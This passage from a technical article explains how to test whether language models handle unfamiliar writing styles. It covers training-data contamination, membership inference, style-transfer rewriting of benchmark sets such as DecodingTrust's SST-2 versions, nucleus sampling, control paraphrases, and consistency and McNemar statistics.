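The training data for the top four models very likely included Shakespeare's sonnets, which is a good reason not to call Shakespearean English unseen. The low Persian scores are harder to interpret. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh consider greater exposure to English poetry a plausible explanation, but they could not confirm it without access to the training data. The overall amount of Persian text in that data cannot fully explain the scores, because they differ between Hafez and Saadi, who both wrote in Persian.

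A model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that it never saw the text in training. GPT-5.2 picked Saadi's real line out of three candidates 85.5% of the time, but could write only 2.6% of the lines itself. It may have recognised the lines from training or chosen them because they suited the rest of the poem.

Later training can also hide what a model learned earlier. The researchers compared two small models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been pretrained on the same text. Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of Shakespeare's lines before tuning and 4.6% after it, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 8.3% to 2.0%. The prompts also differed, so tuning may not account for the whole drop.

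Recitation is also a poor guide to how well a model handles a style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. To check for memorisation, they took passages from 16 little-known books, removed obscure names and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Yet one of them, GPT-5.4, scored 94.2 for writing in the style of a given date, on a scale where genuine passages from the period would score about 100. It had presumably learned the style from other books.

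### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data without asking the model to recite it. The simplest method treats low perplexity as a sign that the model has seen the text. The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict for anyone. A common refinement therefore subtracts the difficulty of the text, as measured by a second model:

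$$s(x) = \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(x) - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{model}}(x)$$

A high score means the model under test predicts the text unusually well. The comparison only works if the reference model has not seen the text, which is hard to arrange for Shakespeare or the Bible. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold.

Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), tried several such methods on models with public training data and found that most did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a large model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. Another is that unseen texts often share many phrases with seen ones.

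They also explained that some earlier tests had looked successful because the texts from the training data were older than the texts from outside it, so a method could score well by detecting the date. Style can mislead in the same way. If the seen texts are tweets and the unseen ones are sermons, a method that merely separates tweets from sermons will appear to detect which texts the model was trained on. Comparing seen and unseen texts in the same style avoids this problem, but there are hardly any unseen texts in King James English, because the whole Bible is online.

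Even a perfect method for detecting training data would only check one text at a time. To estimate how much of a style the training data covers, a tester would need a representative sample of everything written in that style.

### A small model trained only on children's stories

When researchers choose the training text themselves, they know what a model has not seen. The energy scores in the previous section come from *At the Edge of Understanding*, which used a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters (adjustable weights). The model learned from 650 million tokens, all from TinyStories. It reads one character at a time, so that a typo doesn't also change how a word splits into tokens.

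To calculate the energy of a text, the researchers record the model's internal activity at one layer as a list of 512 numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. The sparse autoencoder turns this list into a longer one, $\mathbf{z}$, in which most numbers are zero. Each number in $\mathbf{z}$ gives the strength of one component, a pattern of activity that the autoencoder has learned. It then adds up the active components to rebuild the original list as $D\mathbf{z}$. The energy is

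$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{z} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the rebuilding error divided by its median $s$ on the training stories. The second penalizes unusual components, where $p_i$ is how often component $i$ was active on the training stories. The weight is zero for a component that was active half the time and about 4.6 for one that was active 1% of the time.

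For comparison with the averages in the previous section, stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7. By this measure, they are slightly further from ordinary children's stories than modern poetry is (558.0), but closer than Shakespeare is (600.4).

The score has a clear meaning here because the autoencoder was trained on the same stories as the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model in the study, the researchers used an existing autoencoder trained on chatbot conversations. A high energy therefore means that a text is unlike those conversations, but not necessarily that it is unlike Llama's pretraining data. Outsiders cannot calculate the energy for a closed model because they have no access to its internal activity.

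### Models trained on old books

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They also published each source's share of the text. Digitised books from Harvard's library make up 97.68%, British Library books 1.69%, parliamentary debates 0.36%, scientific papers 0.13% and court proceedings 0.07%. Commercial developers could publish a similar breakdown, but even this one doesn't show how much of the text is in each style, because the Harvard books range from literature to law.

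A little text from after the cutoff date got into the training data. TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other series that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume, so later volumes were included. To keep modern style out of the instruction tuning as well, they took the answers from documents written before 1913 and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

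Luo and colleagues then used TypewriterLM and similar models to test the effect of style directly. They started with HellaSwag, a set of questions in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and kept 5,362 questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 move these into an earlier period, which left 2,048 questions in the prose style of the 1800s. The table gives accuracy in percent.

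| Model | Training text | Modern English | Old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

On questions rewritten in old prose, the two modern models did worse, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 did better. Talkie-1930's small gain was not statistically significant. If the rewriting had only damaged the questions or made them harder, every model should have lost accuracy. Familiarity with the old material is a much better explanation for why some models improved and others got worse.

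The experiment does not completely isolate style, because the rewritten set is smaller and the rewriting changed the setting as well as the wording. For example, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B lost 12 points in old prose but still had the highest accuracy, so familiarity with the style was not enough for weaker models to overtake it.

Testers could use this design when a commercial model does worse on film reviews in 19th-century English, by running the same reviews on a model trained on 19th-century text. If both models do worse, that would suggest the reviews are damaged or difficult, but if only the commercial model does, the unfamiliar style is the more likely cause.

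### When style decides which answer is more probable

Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, came first in one part of the *Chronologic* test. Each of the test's 866 questions specifies a historical setting. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have judged the British politician Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The correct answers come from texts of the period.

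Underwood and colleagues tested open models on questions with one genuine answer and three to seven wrong ones, some of which modern language models had written. They calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer and took the most probable answer per token as the model's choice. Random guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for three groups of questions: filling in missing text, writing a passage to order, and knowledge and inference.

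| Model | Main training text | Missing text | Passages | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 13B | before 1931 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie-web 13B | modern web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | modern | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | modern | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | modern, then period | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

On the first two groups, the ordinary Qwen models did worse than guessing. Underwood and colleagues explain that these answers are long enough for their style to determine the probability a model assigns them. A model trained on modern text can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a correct one in Victorian English. Fine-tuning on period text raised the smaller Qwen model's score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%. A fairly small amount of later training can therefore greatly change a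 model's stylistic preferences, which makes them hard to infer from pretraining data alone.

The ranking was very different when the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them. The Talkie-1930 model in the table scored 1.5% on missing text, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0%. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date better than the instruction-tuned version of Talkie-1930, with 99.3 points against 87.7. GPT-6 Astra's much greater ability explains part of this gap, but a model trained mostly on modern text can evidently handle an older style well.

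The answer options in a style test therefore matter. If they are long passages, their style can determine which one the model chooses. In a test on film reviews, the options are just the words "positive" and "negative", which stay the same however the review is written, so a model's bias towards modern wording should have much less effect.

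## Rewriting a test set in another style

When testers rewrite an existing test set in another style, the result depends heavily on the rewriter, because anything it adds or leaves out can be mistaken for an effect of style.

### The DecodingTrust set

Wang and colleagues made ten rewritten versions of each of the 872 development sentences in SST-2. Including the originals, this gave 9,592 prompts, which cost about $26 to run on GPT-4.

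Two of the ten versions change individual words. "Augment" adds misspellings, extra spaces and similar noise. Wang and colleagues took its settings from HELM, an earlier evaluation of language models, but raised the misspelling rate to 0.2. "Shake-W" uses a free online translator to replace words with Shakespearean ones.

The other eight versions rewrite whole sentences in four styles (tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and romantic poetry), each at two strengths. The strengths are labelled p = 0 and p = 0.6 (explained below). One review says that a film's raw emotions will strike a nerve with certain viewers. The table shows the words used for those viewers in each Shakespearean version.

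| Version | Who will feel it |
|---|---|
| Original | "anyone who 's ever had family trauma" |
| Shake-W | "anyone who is't 's ev'r hadst family trauma" |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | "any man that ever hath been afeard of his own family" |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | "any whose family's ever been maimed" |

Shake-W keeps the meaning but gets the grammar wrong, since "hadst" belongs with "thou". The sentence-level versions read better but stray further from the original meaning. Trauma becomes fear of one's own family in one version and injury to the family in the next. The label is probably still correct here because the raw emotions still strike a nerve in every version.

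### Removing one style and adding another

The sentence-level rewrites follow a method from Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. The obvious way to train a rewriter is to show it many pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles, but such pairs are scarce. Krishna and colleagues make their own:

1. They take real sentences in the target style, such as Bible verses, and run them through a paraphrasing model. The paraphrases keep most of the meaning but lose much of the style.
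2. They train a second model to turn each paraphrase back into the original verse. In doing so, it learns to add biblical features to plain text.
3. To rewrite a new sentence $s$, they first paraphrase it, which removes its own style, and then apply the biblical model:

$$\bar{s} = f_{\text{Bible}}(f_{\text{para}}(s))$$

Both models are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The paraphraser has to change the wording a lot to remove the old style, so Krishna and colleagues trained it only on pairs of sentences with similar meanings, few words in common and a different word order. This filtering reduced the training data from 51 million pairs to about 75,000.

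To see how much style the paraphraser removes, the researchers trained a classifier to tell 11 styles apart. It recognised the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases still keep some style, since guessing among 11 equally common styles would be right about 9% of the time. Paraphrasing the text first still helps the rewriting. When the researchers skipped this step on a Shakespeare dataset, the share of outputs that a classifier recognised as the target style fell from 71.7% to 40.1%.

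The method suits a sentiment test because it aims to preserve the opinions in the text. Many earlier systems treated a change from positive to negative sentiment as a change of style, which would make the original labels useless.

A less obvious weakness, however, is that the rewrites may be poorer in the styles that the test treats as unfamiliar. The second model was trained on 5.2 million tweets, but on only 34,800 sentences of the Bible, 29,800 of romantic poetry and 27,500 of Shakespeare. Wang and colleagues presumably used models trained on this collection, since it includes all four of their styles. If so, their rewriting model had the least training data in the unfamiliar styles. Poorer rewrites would lower a model's accuracy, and the drop would look just like the effect the test is meant to measure.

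### Greedy decoding and top-p sampling

The two strengths come from two ways of choosing words. In greedy decoding, the rewriting model always takes the most probable next token. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, it draws at random from a shortlist. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines the shortlist, or nucleus, as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold $p$. The model then rescales the probabilities in the nucleus $N$ so that they add up to 1:

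$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in N} p(y')} & \text{if } y \in N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a biblical rewriter has written "the jests did not" and needs the next word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability | Running total | Chance at p = 0 | Chance at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.35 | 0.35 | 100% | 50% |
| delight | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 29% |
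| gladden | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 21% |
| move | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| comfort | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0, the shortlist contains only "please", so the method is the same as greedy decoding. At p = 0.6, the shortlist contains "please", "delight" and "gladden", because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.55. The probability of choosing "please" becomes 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%.

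The most probable word is often the plainest one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that text written by maximising probability is "too probable", with a less varied vocabulary than human writing. Sampling allows rarer words like "gladden", which often make a style recognisable. But a less probable word may also fit the original sentence less well, and each choice influences the words after it. Even if the sampler took the most probable word nine times out of ten, about 88% of 20-word sentences would contain at least one less probable word ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$).

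One SST-2 review complains that a film, though "determined to be fun", has humour that "did n't quite engage this adult". At p = 0, the biblical rewriter changed "fun" to "merry" and the complaint to "did not quite entice this adult". At p = 0.6, it changed "fun" to "a pleasure to all flesh", which sounds far more biblical. But the complaint, which determines the review's label, became "that the quench not yet engaged this adult", which makes little sense.

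Krishna and colleagues measured this trade-off when rewriting tweets as Shakespeare and Shakespeare as tweets:

| Setting | Recognised as target style (%) | Similarity to the input (out of 100) | Fluent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 81.1 |
| p = 0.6 | 31.1 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 68.3 |

They also asked people to judge 150 rewrites per setting on another dataset, which pairs Shakespeare's plays with modern versions. The judges accepted 79.3% as paraphrases of the input at p = 0, the most faithful setting, and 54.0% at p = 0.9.

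Wang and colleagues describe both their settings as semantic preserving, which seems generous for p = 0.6. If a model does worse at p = 0.6 than at p = 0, the cause may be the stronger style, or the sentences may have lost more of their meaning.

### Instructing a language model to rewrite

Testers can now ask a general-purpose language model for the rewrite, without collecting text or training a separate model for every style. A typical prompt in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) instructs the model to replace plain language with rich imagery, or the reverse. It ends with the rules "Preserve the original meaning" and "Output only the rewritten text."

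A short prompt doesn't specify the features of a style, so a model asked to write like a non-native speaker, for example, may produce a caricature. To test whether AI reviewers of scientific papers respond to the writing as well as the research, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in four ways (*Style over Substance?*, 2026). They avoided caricature by giving the model lists of features from linguistics research.

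The prompt for the non-native version specified a narrower vocabulary, fewer stock academic phrases and less varied sentences, but no grammatical errors. The prompt for the native version specified a broader vocabulary, more stock phrases and more varied sentences. The other two versions varied how confident the author sounded through hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters, such as "clearly". All four prompts included the same rules, which listed what must not change and required the rewriter to keep the text's length and structure.

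For example, the original "Systematically studying such effects is challenging" became "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult" in the non-native version. The low-confidence version replaced "is challenging" with "appears challenging".

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then counted stylistic features to check that the style had changed. Hedges rose from 1.5 per 1,000 words in the originals to 13.6 in the low-confidence papers. The change in the non-native papers was much smaller, with a standard measure of vocabulary diversity falling from 60.8 to 58.0. Depending on the version, 57% to 80% of the sentences were unchanged. The study therefore tests subtle differences between fluent writers, and its results may not apply to a beginner's English.

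Hedging also comes close to changing the content. The rewriter had instructions to change the tone of a claim but not its strength, and tone and strength are hard to separate. In a sentiment test, "this film fails" and "this film may not entirely succeed" are different opinions. Testers who work with reviews should treat the strength of an opinion as part of its meaning.

When a style is hard to describe, the tester can give the model an example of it. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, had the model analyse the example before rewriting. The analysis follows the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied which grammatical features suit which situations. They tested this method with small Llama models on tasks such as imitating an author and making text more formal. The method conveyed the style at least as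 well as simpler prompts did and preserved much more of the meaning. An earlier method had models describe a style with adjectives like "persuasive", which could easily lead a rewriter to add its own arguments.

### A tweet as news, and a news sentence as a tweet

Suppose a sentiment test contains this invented tweet, with the label "negative":

> @RoxyCinema 2nd time this month the 7pm film started 40 mins late. never again tbh #fail

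A faithful news version would be:

> A customer of the Roxy Cinema complained that its 7pm film had started 40 minutes late for the second time this month, and said they would not go back.

"Complained" is a better choice than "reported" because it keeps some of the annoyance in "#fail". "A customer" is a small inference, since the tweet only implies that the writer had a ticket. A careless rewriter might produce this instead:

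> LEEDS, Friday – Customers of the Roxy Cinema have reported repeated delays to evening films, a spokesperson confirmed.

This sounds more like a newspaper, but the city, the day, the spokesperson and the other customers are made up. It also leaves out the 40 minutes and the decision never to return, which were most of the reason for the label.

Now take a news sentence from a test in which the model has to decide whether the writer supports a closure, opposes it or takes no side. The correct label is "no side":

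> The council said on Friday that 1,200 people had signed a petition against closing the Roxy Cinema.

Here are two possible tweets:

> 1,200 ppl have signed a petition against closing the Roxy Cinema, council said Fri

> 1,200 of us say NO to closing the Roxy!! #SaveTheRoxy

The second version reads more like a real tweet, but its writer has joined the petition, so the correct label is now "opposes". The first version keeps the original label, but little besides its abbreviations makes it read like a tweet. The table lists what the rewriter should do in each direction.

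| | Tweet to news | News to tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay | The 7pm film, the 40 minutes, the second time this month, the complaint, the decision not to return | The 1,200 people, the aim of the petition, the council as the source, the writer's neutrality |
| Should change | The @-address becomes a name; "mins" becomes "minutes"; "tbh" and the hashtag go; the opinion is attributed to a customer | "People" and "Friday" become abbreviations; the attribution moves to the end |
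| Tempting to invent | A place, a date, an official source, more customers | An opinion, a first-person "us", a campaign hashtag |

Rewriting a text in another style can change its content to suit that style. In one of Krishna and colleagues' biblical rewrites, the tweet "Ok will get back to you ASAP!" became "And he said, All right; I will return." The extra speaker probably appears because the Bible contains a lot of reported speech. In a Shakespearean rewrite, classes at a place called Ray Hubbard became classes at "the house of the Dukedom".

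An instruction for turning tweets into news could therefore read:

> Rewrite this message as a sentence from a news report. Use the third person, full words and standard punctuation. Attribute any opinion to the person who wrote the message. Keep every fact, number and opinion, and keep each opinion as strong as it is now. Do not add a source, date, place or reason that is not in the message. Output only the rewritten sentence.

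### Choosing the texts, the rewriter and the strength

Real tweets contain slang and mistakes that a rewriter might never produce, but they differ from film reviews in more than style, a problem that Macharla Vasu and colleagues also raise for research papers. Texts that already exist in two styles, such as Shakespeare's plays and their modern versions, avoid this problem but rarely come with labels for the task. A reasonable compromise is to rewrite the main test set and add a smaller set of real tweets that people have labelled. If a model does much worse on the real tweets, the rewritten ones may be too easy, or the real ones could be about harder subjects.

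Testers must also choose whether to rewrite the test set with one model or several. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a single model so that every AI reviewer would receive the same rewrites. But with only one model, a tester cannot separate the effect of biblical style from the effect of other features of that model's writing. The tested model may also perform better on text written by a model from its own family.

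*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tested whether rewriting academic abstracts hides the author's native language, addresses both problems. It used three rewriters, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o, and no model classified an abstract it had rewritten. A style test could use the same design and report results separately for each rewriter. If accuracy falls by a similar amount on every rewriter's biblical version, the style is a more likely cause than something specific to one rewriter.

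The same study used three prompts of increasing strength, from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. Testing several strengths also helps when measuring the effect of style, because a single strong rewrite may exaggerate the drop in performance that ordinary users would see. But stronger rewriting tends to damage the meaning of more sentences, as the figures for top-p sampling suggest, so the tester needs to check the meaning at each strength before attributing a larger drop to style.

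### Why machine rewriting may make a test too easy

Language models tend to move other people's text towards their own style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories under every one of three instructions, which made 2,700 rewrites. The instructions were to improve the story, to improve it while keeping the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it.

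All three models changed the stories in the same direction on all 13 features that van Nuenen measured. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, words became longer and vocabulary became more varied. This happened even when the prompt said only "rewrite". Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller on average but did not reverse them. This request was better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than at making them keep contractions and other informal features.

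Language models probably handle polished standard prose best, since they were trained on so much of it. If a rewriter tidies up a tweet or a learner's essay while changing its style, the test will be easier than one made of real tweets or essays. The DecodingTrust tweets already look tidy, even though an older kind of rewriter produced them. In the paper's example at p = 0, "you do n't" becomes "Yall don't", but the rest of the sentence still praises the film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance", which is wording few people use in tweets.

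Rewriting a test set in another style can raise accuracy by tidying the text and lower it by damaging the meaning. A moderate drop in accuracy may therefore hide two larger errors that partly cancel out.

van Nuenen's models had no target style to aim for, and a detailed instruction may resist the pull better than a general request to keep the author's voice. Testers can check by counting features such as contractions, abbreviations and misspellings in the rewrites and in a sample of genuine texts. If real tweets contain many more of them, the prompt needs to ask for them explicitly.

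### A control set of plain paraphrases

A biblical rewrite changes the wording as well as the style, and a model may stumble over new wording in any style. To separate the two, the tester can add a control set in which the rewriter paraphrases each text without giving it a new style. The total accuracy drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{style}} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{paraphrase}}) + (A_{\text{paraphrase}} - A_{\text{style}})$$

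Suppose a model scores 94% on the originals, 91% on the plain paraphrases and 85% on the biblical versions. The score drops three points with rewording and another six with the change to biblical style. Some of those six points may be lost because the biblical versions don't fully preserve the meaning, so researchers still need to check the rewrites even when they use plain paraphrases as a control.

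None of DecodingTrust's ten versions is a plain paraphrase. Wang and colleagues compare the rarer styles with tweets, but the tweet rewriter had far more training text, so any difference could reflect either the familiarity of the style or the quality of the rewrites. Their method produces a plain paraphrase of every sentence as an intermediate step, and these paraphrases would have been a better control. A tester who uses the same method only needs to save them.

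The control also accounts for the formatting of SST-2, which stores its sentences in lower case with stray spaces, as in "film 's". Rewriters usually correct this, which could make a sentence easier to read, but the correction affects both the paraphrases and the biblical versions.

When a language model is instructed to rewrite the test set, the control paraphrases should come from the same model under the same rules, with the list of style features removed. They should also change about as many words as the styled version. Even then, van Nuenen's results suggest that a plain "rewrite" will be more polished than the original. If the polish makes the paraphrases easier than the originals, comparing the styled version with them will overstate the effect of style, so the study should also report accuracy on the originals.

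A narrower control can test one suspected cause at a time. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) examines models that check claims against evidence. The researchers had language models rewrite the claims, and they also inserted words typical of machine-written text into the original claims. If the inserted words alone change a model's verdict, vocabulary is at least part of the cause.

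The peer-review study shows why a control is useful. Three of its six AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.7, gave both the confident and the hesitant papers lower average scores than the originals, though GLM 4.7's difference for the confident papers was not statistically significant. Gemini's averages on a ten-point scale were 5.29 for the originals, 4.74 for the confident versions and 4.52 for the hesitant ones. Since the two rewrites change confidence in opposite directions, part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. A set of plain paraphrases would have shown how much. The study's main comparison, between the confident and hesitant papers, is less likely to be affected by this because the same model rewrote both.

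## Scoring a model for consistency across styles

Once the test set exists in several styles, the tester runs the model on every version of every text and scores the answers for both accuracy and consistency. Both scores are needed because a model can have high accuracy in every style and still change some of its answers when the style changes, while a consistent model can give the same wrong answers in every style.

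### Five measures

Suppose there are $N$ texts, each in its original form (version 0) and in $S$ other styles. Let $\hat{y}_{i,s}$ be the model's answer to text $i$ in version $s$, and let $r_{i,s}$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on version $s$ is

$$A_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i,s}$$

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | $A_0 - A_s$ | Percentage points lost when the style changes |
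| Relative drop | $(A_0 - A_s)/A_0$ | Share of the original accuracy lost |
| Worst-style accuracy | $\min_s A_s$ | Accuracy on the version the model handles worst |
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{i,s} \neq \hat{y}_{i,0}]$ | Share of texts whose answer differs from the answer to the original |
| All-styles accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_{s=0}^{S} r_{i,s}$ | Share of texts the model gets right in every version |

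When a question has only two possible answers, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. With three or more, a model can also switch between two wrong answers, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy.

The next table shows the measures for five invented models. Each model labels 100 reviews, half of them positive, in their original wording, rewritten as tweets, and rewritten in biblical English. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the drop and the flip rate are averages over the two rewritten versions.

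| Model | Original accuracy | Drop | Worst style | Flip rate | All styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Wrong on the same 10 reviews in every version | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong on 10 different reviews in each version | 90 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Weak only in biblical English | 98 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |

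The model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy drop and a flip rate of zero, the best possible scores, although it ignores the review. The last model scores worse on both measures but is far more accurate on every version of the reviews. The third and fourth models have the same drop and the same worst-style accuracy, and differ only in the last two columns.

All-styles accuracy is the hardest of the five to game, but it doesn't distinguish between two faults. A score of 80% could come from a model that is always wrong on the same 20 reviews or from one that gets a few different reviews wrong in each style. Adding styles can also lower the score but never raise it. A random guesser gets 12.5% with three versions and about 0.05% with eleven, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

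Relative drop understates the loss on two-way tasks because it doesn't account for the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A model that falls from 60% to 50% has a relative drop of 17%, but it has lost its entire advantage over guessing.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, as a sign of information the model has stored but doesn't always retrieve. This measure works for the paper's open questions about facts and mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, but not for sentiment, because random guessing across eleven versions of each review would get almost every review right at least once.

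### DecodingTrust's results

Wang and colleagues ran the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the original SST-2 sentences and ten rewrites of them. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the drop in percentage points.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 94.38 |
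| Augment | 87.39 (1.26) | 93.81 (0.57) |
| Shake-W | 83.26 (5.39) | 92.66 (1.72) |
| Tweet, p = 0 | 82.00 (6.65) | 90.37 (4.01) |
| Tweet, p = 0.6 | 80.96 (7.69) | 90.60 (3.78) |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 80.05 (8.60) | 89.11 (5.27) |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 64.56 (24.09) | 83.14 (11.24) |
| Bible, p = 0 | 70.99 (17.66) | 84.52 (9.86) |
| Bible, p = 0.6 | 63.07 (25.58) | 83.14 (11.24) |
| Poetry, p = 0 | 68.58 (20.07) | 86.01 (8.37) |
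| Poetry, p = 0.6 | 69.27 (19.38) | 85.78 (8.60) |

GPT-4's score fell less than GPT-3.5's on every version. On the Bible set at p = 0.6, the relative drop was 11.9% for GPT-4 and 28.9% for GPT-3.5. Guessing would score roughly 50%, so GPT-4 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing and GPT-3.5 lost about two thirds.

Wang and colleagues conclude that less common styles hurt performance more. The sentence-level results are consistent with this, although some of the loss may come from rewrites that no longer match their labels. The strength of the rewrite also matters, but its effect varies by style. Going from p = 0 to p = 0.6 lowered GPT-3.5's score by another 15 points on Shakespeare but did not lower it on poetry. Its worst style is poetry at p = 0 and the Bible at p = 0.6, so a claim about a model's "worst style" should state the strength. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency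 in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) similarly computes a separate flip rate for each strength of change.

DecodingTrust's summary score for style is the unweighted mean of the accuracies. Over the ten rewritten versions, this mean is 87.9% for GPT-4 and 75.0% for GPT-3.5. It counts Shakespearean English three times and tweets twice, and it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 fell below 65% on two versions.

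### What accuracy leaves open

The published accuracies are not enough to work out how often GPT-4 changed its answer. It got 823 of the 872 original sentences right and 725 of the Bible versions at p = 0.6, a net loss of 98. If $b$ sentences went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, then $b - c = 98$, but the table gives neither number.

GPT-4 got 49 of the originals wrong, so $c$ can be anything from 0 to 49, and $b$ anything from 98 to 147. These are the two extremes:

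| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 725 | 676 |
| Right, then wrong ($b$) | 98 | 147 |
| Wrong, then right ($c$) | 0 | 49 |
| Wrong in both versions | 49 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 11.2% | 22.5% |

The case in the right-hand column is unlikely, since GPT-4 would have had to understand every sentence in biblical English that it missed in plain English. But two models with identical accuracies could still differ a good deal in consistency.

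All-styles accuracy is even less certain. It cannot exceed 83.1%, GPT-4's accuracy on the versions where it did worst. GPT-4 gave 1,103 wrong answers across the eleven versions, enough for each of the 872 sentences to have at least one, so the table is consistent with a score of zero. If errors fell independently in each version, the score would be about 26%. The real figure is probably well above that, because hard sentences tend to be hard in several versions. Readers can calculate the exact score when a tester publishes the model's answer to every item.

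Faghih and colleagues show that the gap between accuracy and consistency can be large. They gave 13 models questions in their original wording and in paraphrases, some with a set tone such as formal or casual, and compared each model's original answer with its most common result across the wordings. For the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original answers and the most common results were equally accurate but differed on 23.12% of the questions. Some of those differences may not involve a correct answer, because answers were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and a change between the last two also counts.

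### McNemar's test

A small accuracy drop may be due to chance. The usual check is to calculate how likely a drop that large would be if the new style made no difference. Because the model was tested on the same 872 sentences in both styles, the two accuracies are not independent, so the ordinary formula for comparing two separate samples doesn't apply.

The statistician McNemar published a test for such paired results in 1947. It ignores every item the model got right both times or wrong both times, and asks whether the flips lean in one direction:

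$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

If style makes no difference, a flip is as likely to help as to hurt, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal and $z$ should be near 0. A result is statistically significant at the common 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

On Shake-W, GPT-4 got 808 sentences right, a net loss of 15. Whether that is significant depends on the number of flips behind it:

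| Right, then wrong ($b$) | Wrong, then right ($c$) | Flip rate | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.7% | 3.87 |
| 36 | 21 | 6.5% | 1.99 |
| 37 | 22 | 6.8% | 1.95 |
| 64 | 49 | 13.0% | 1.41 |

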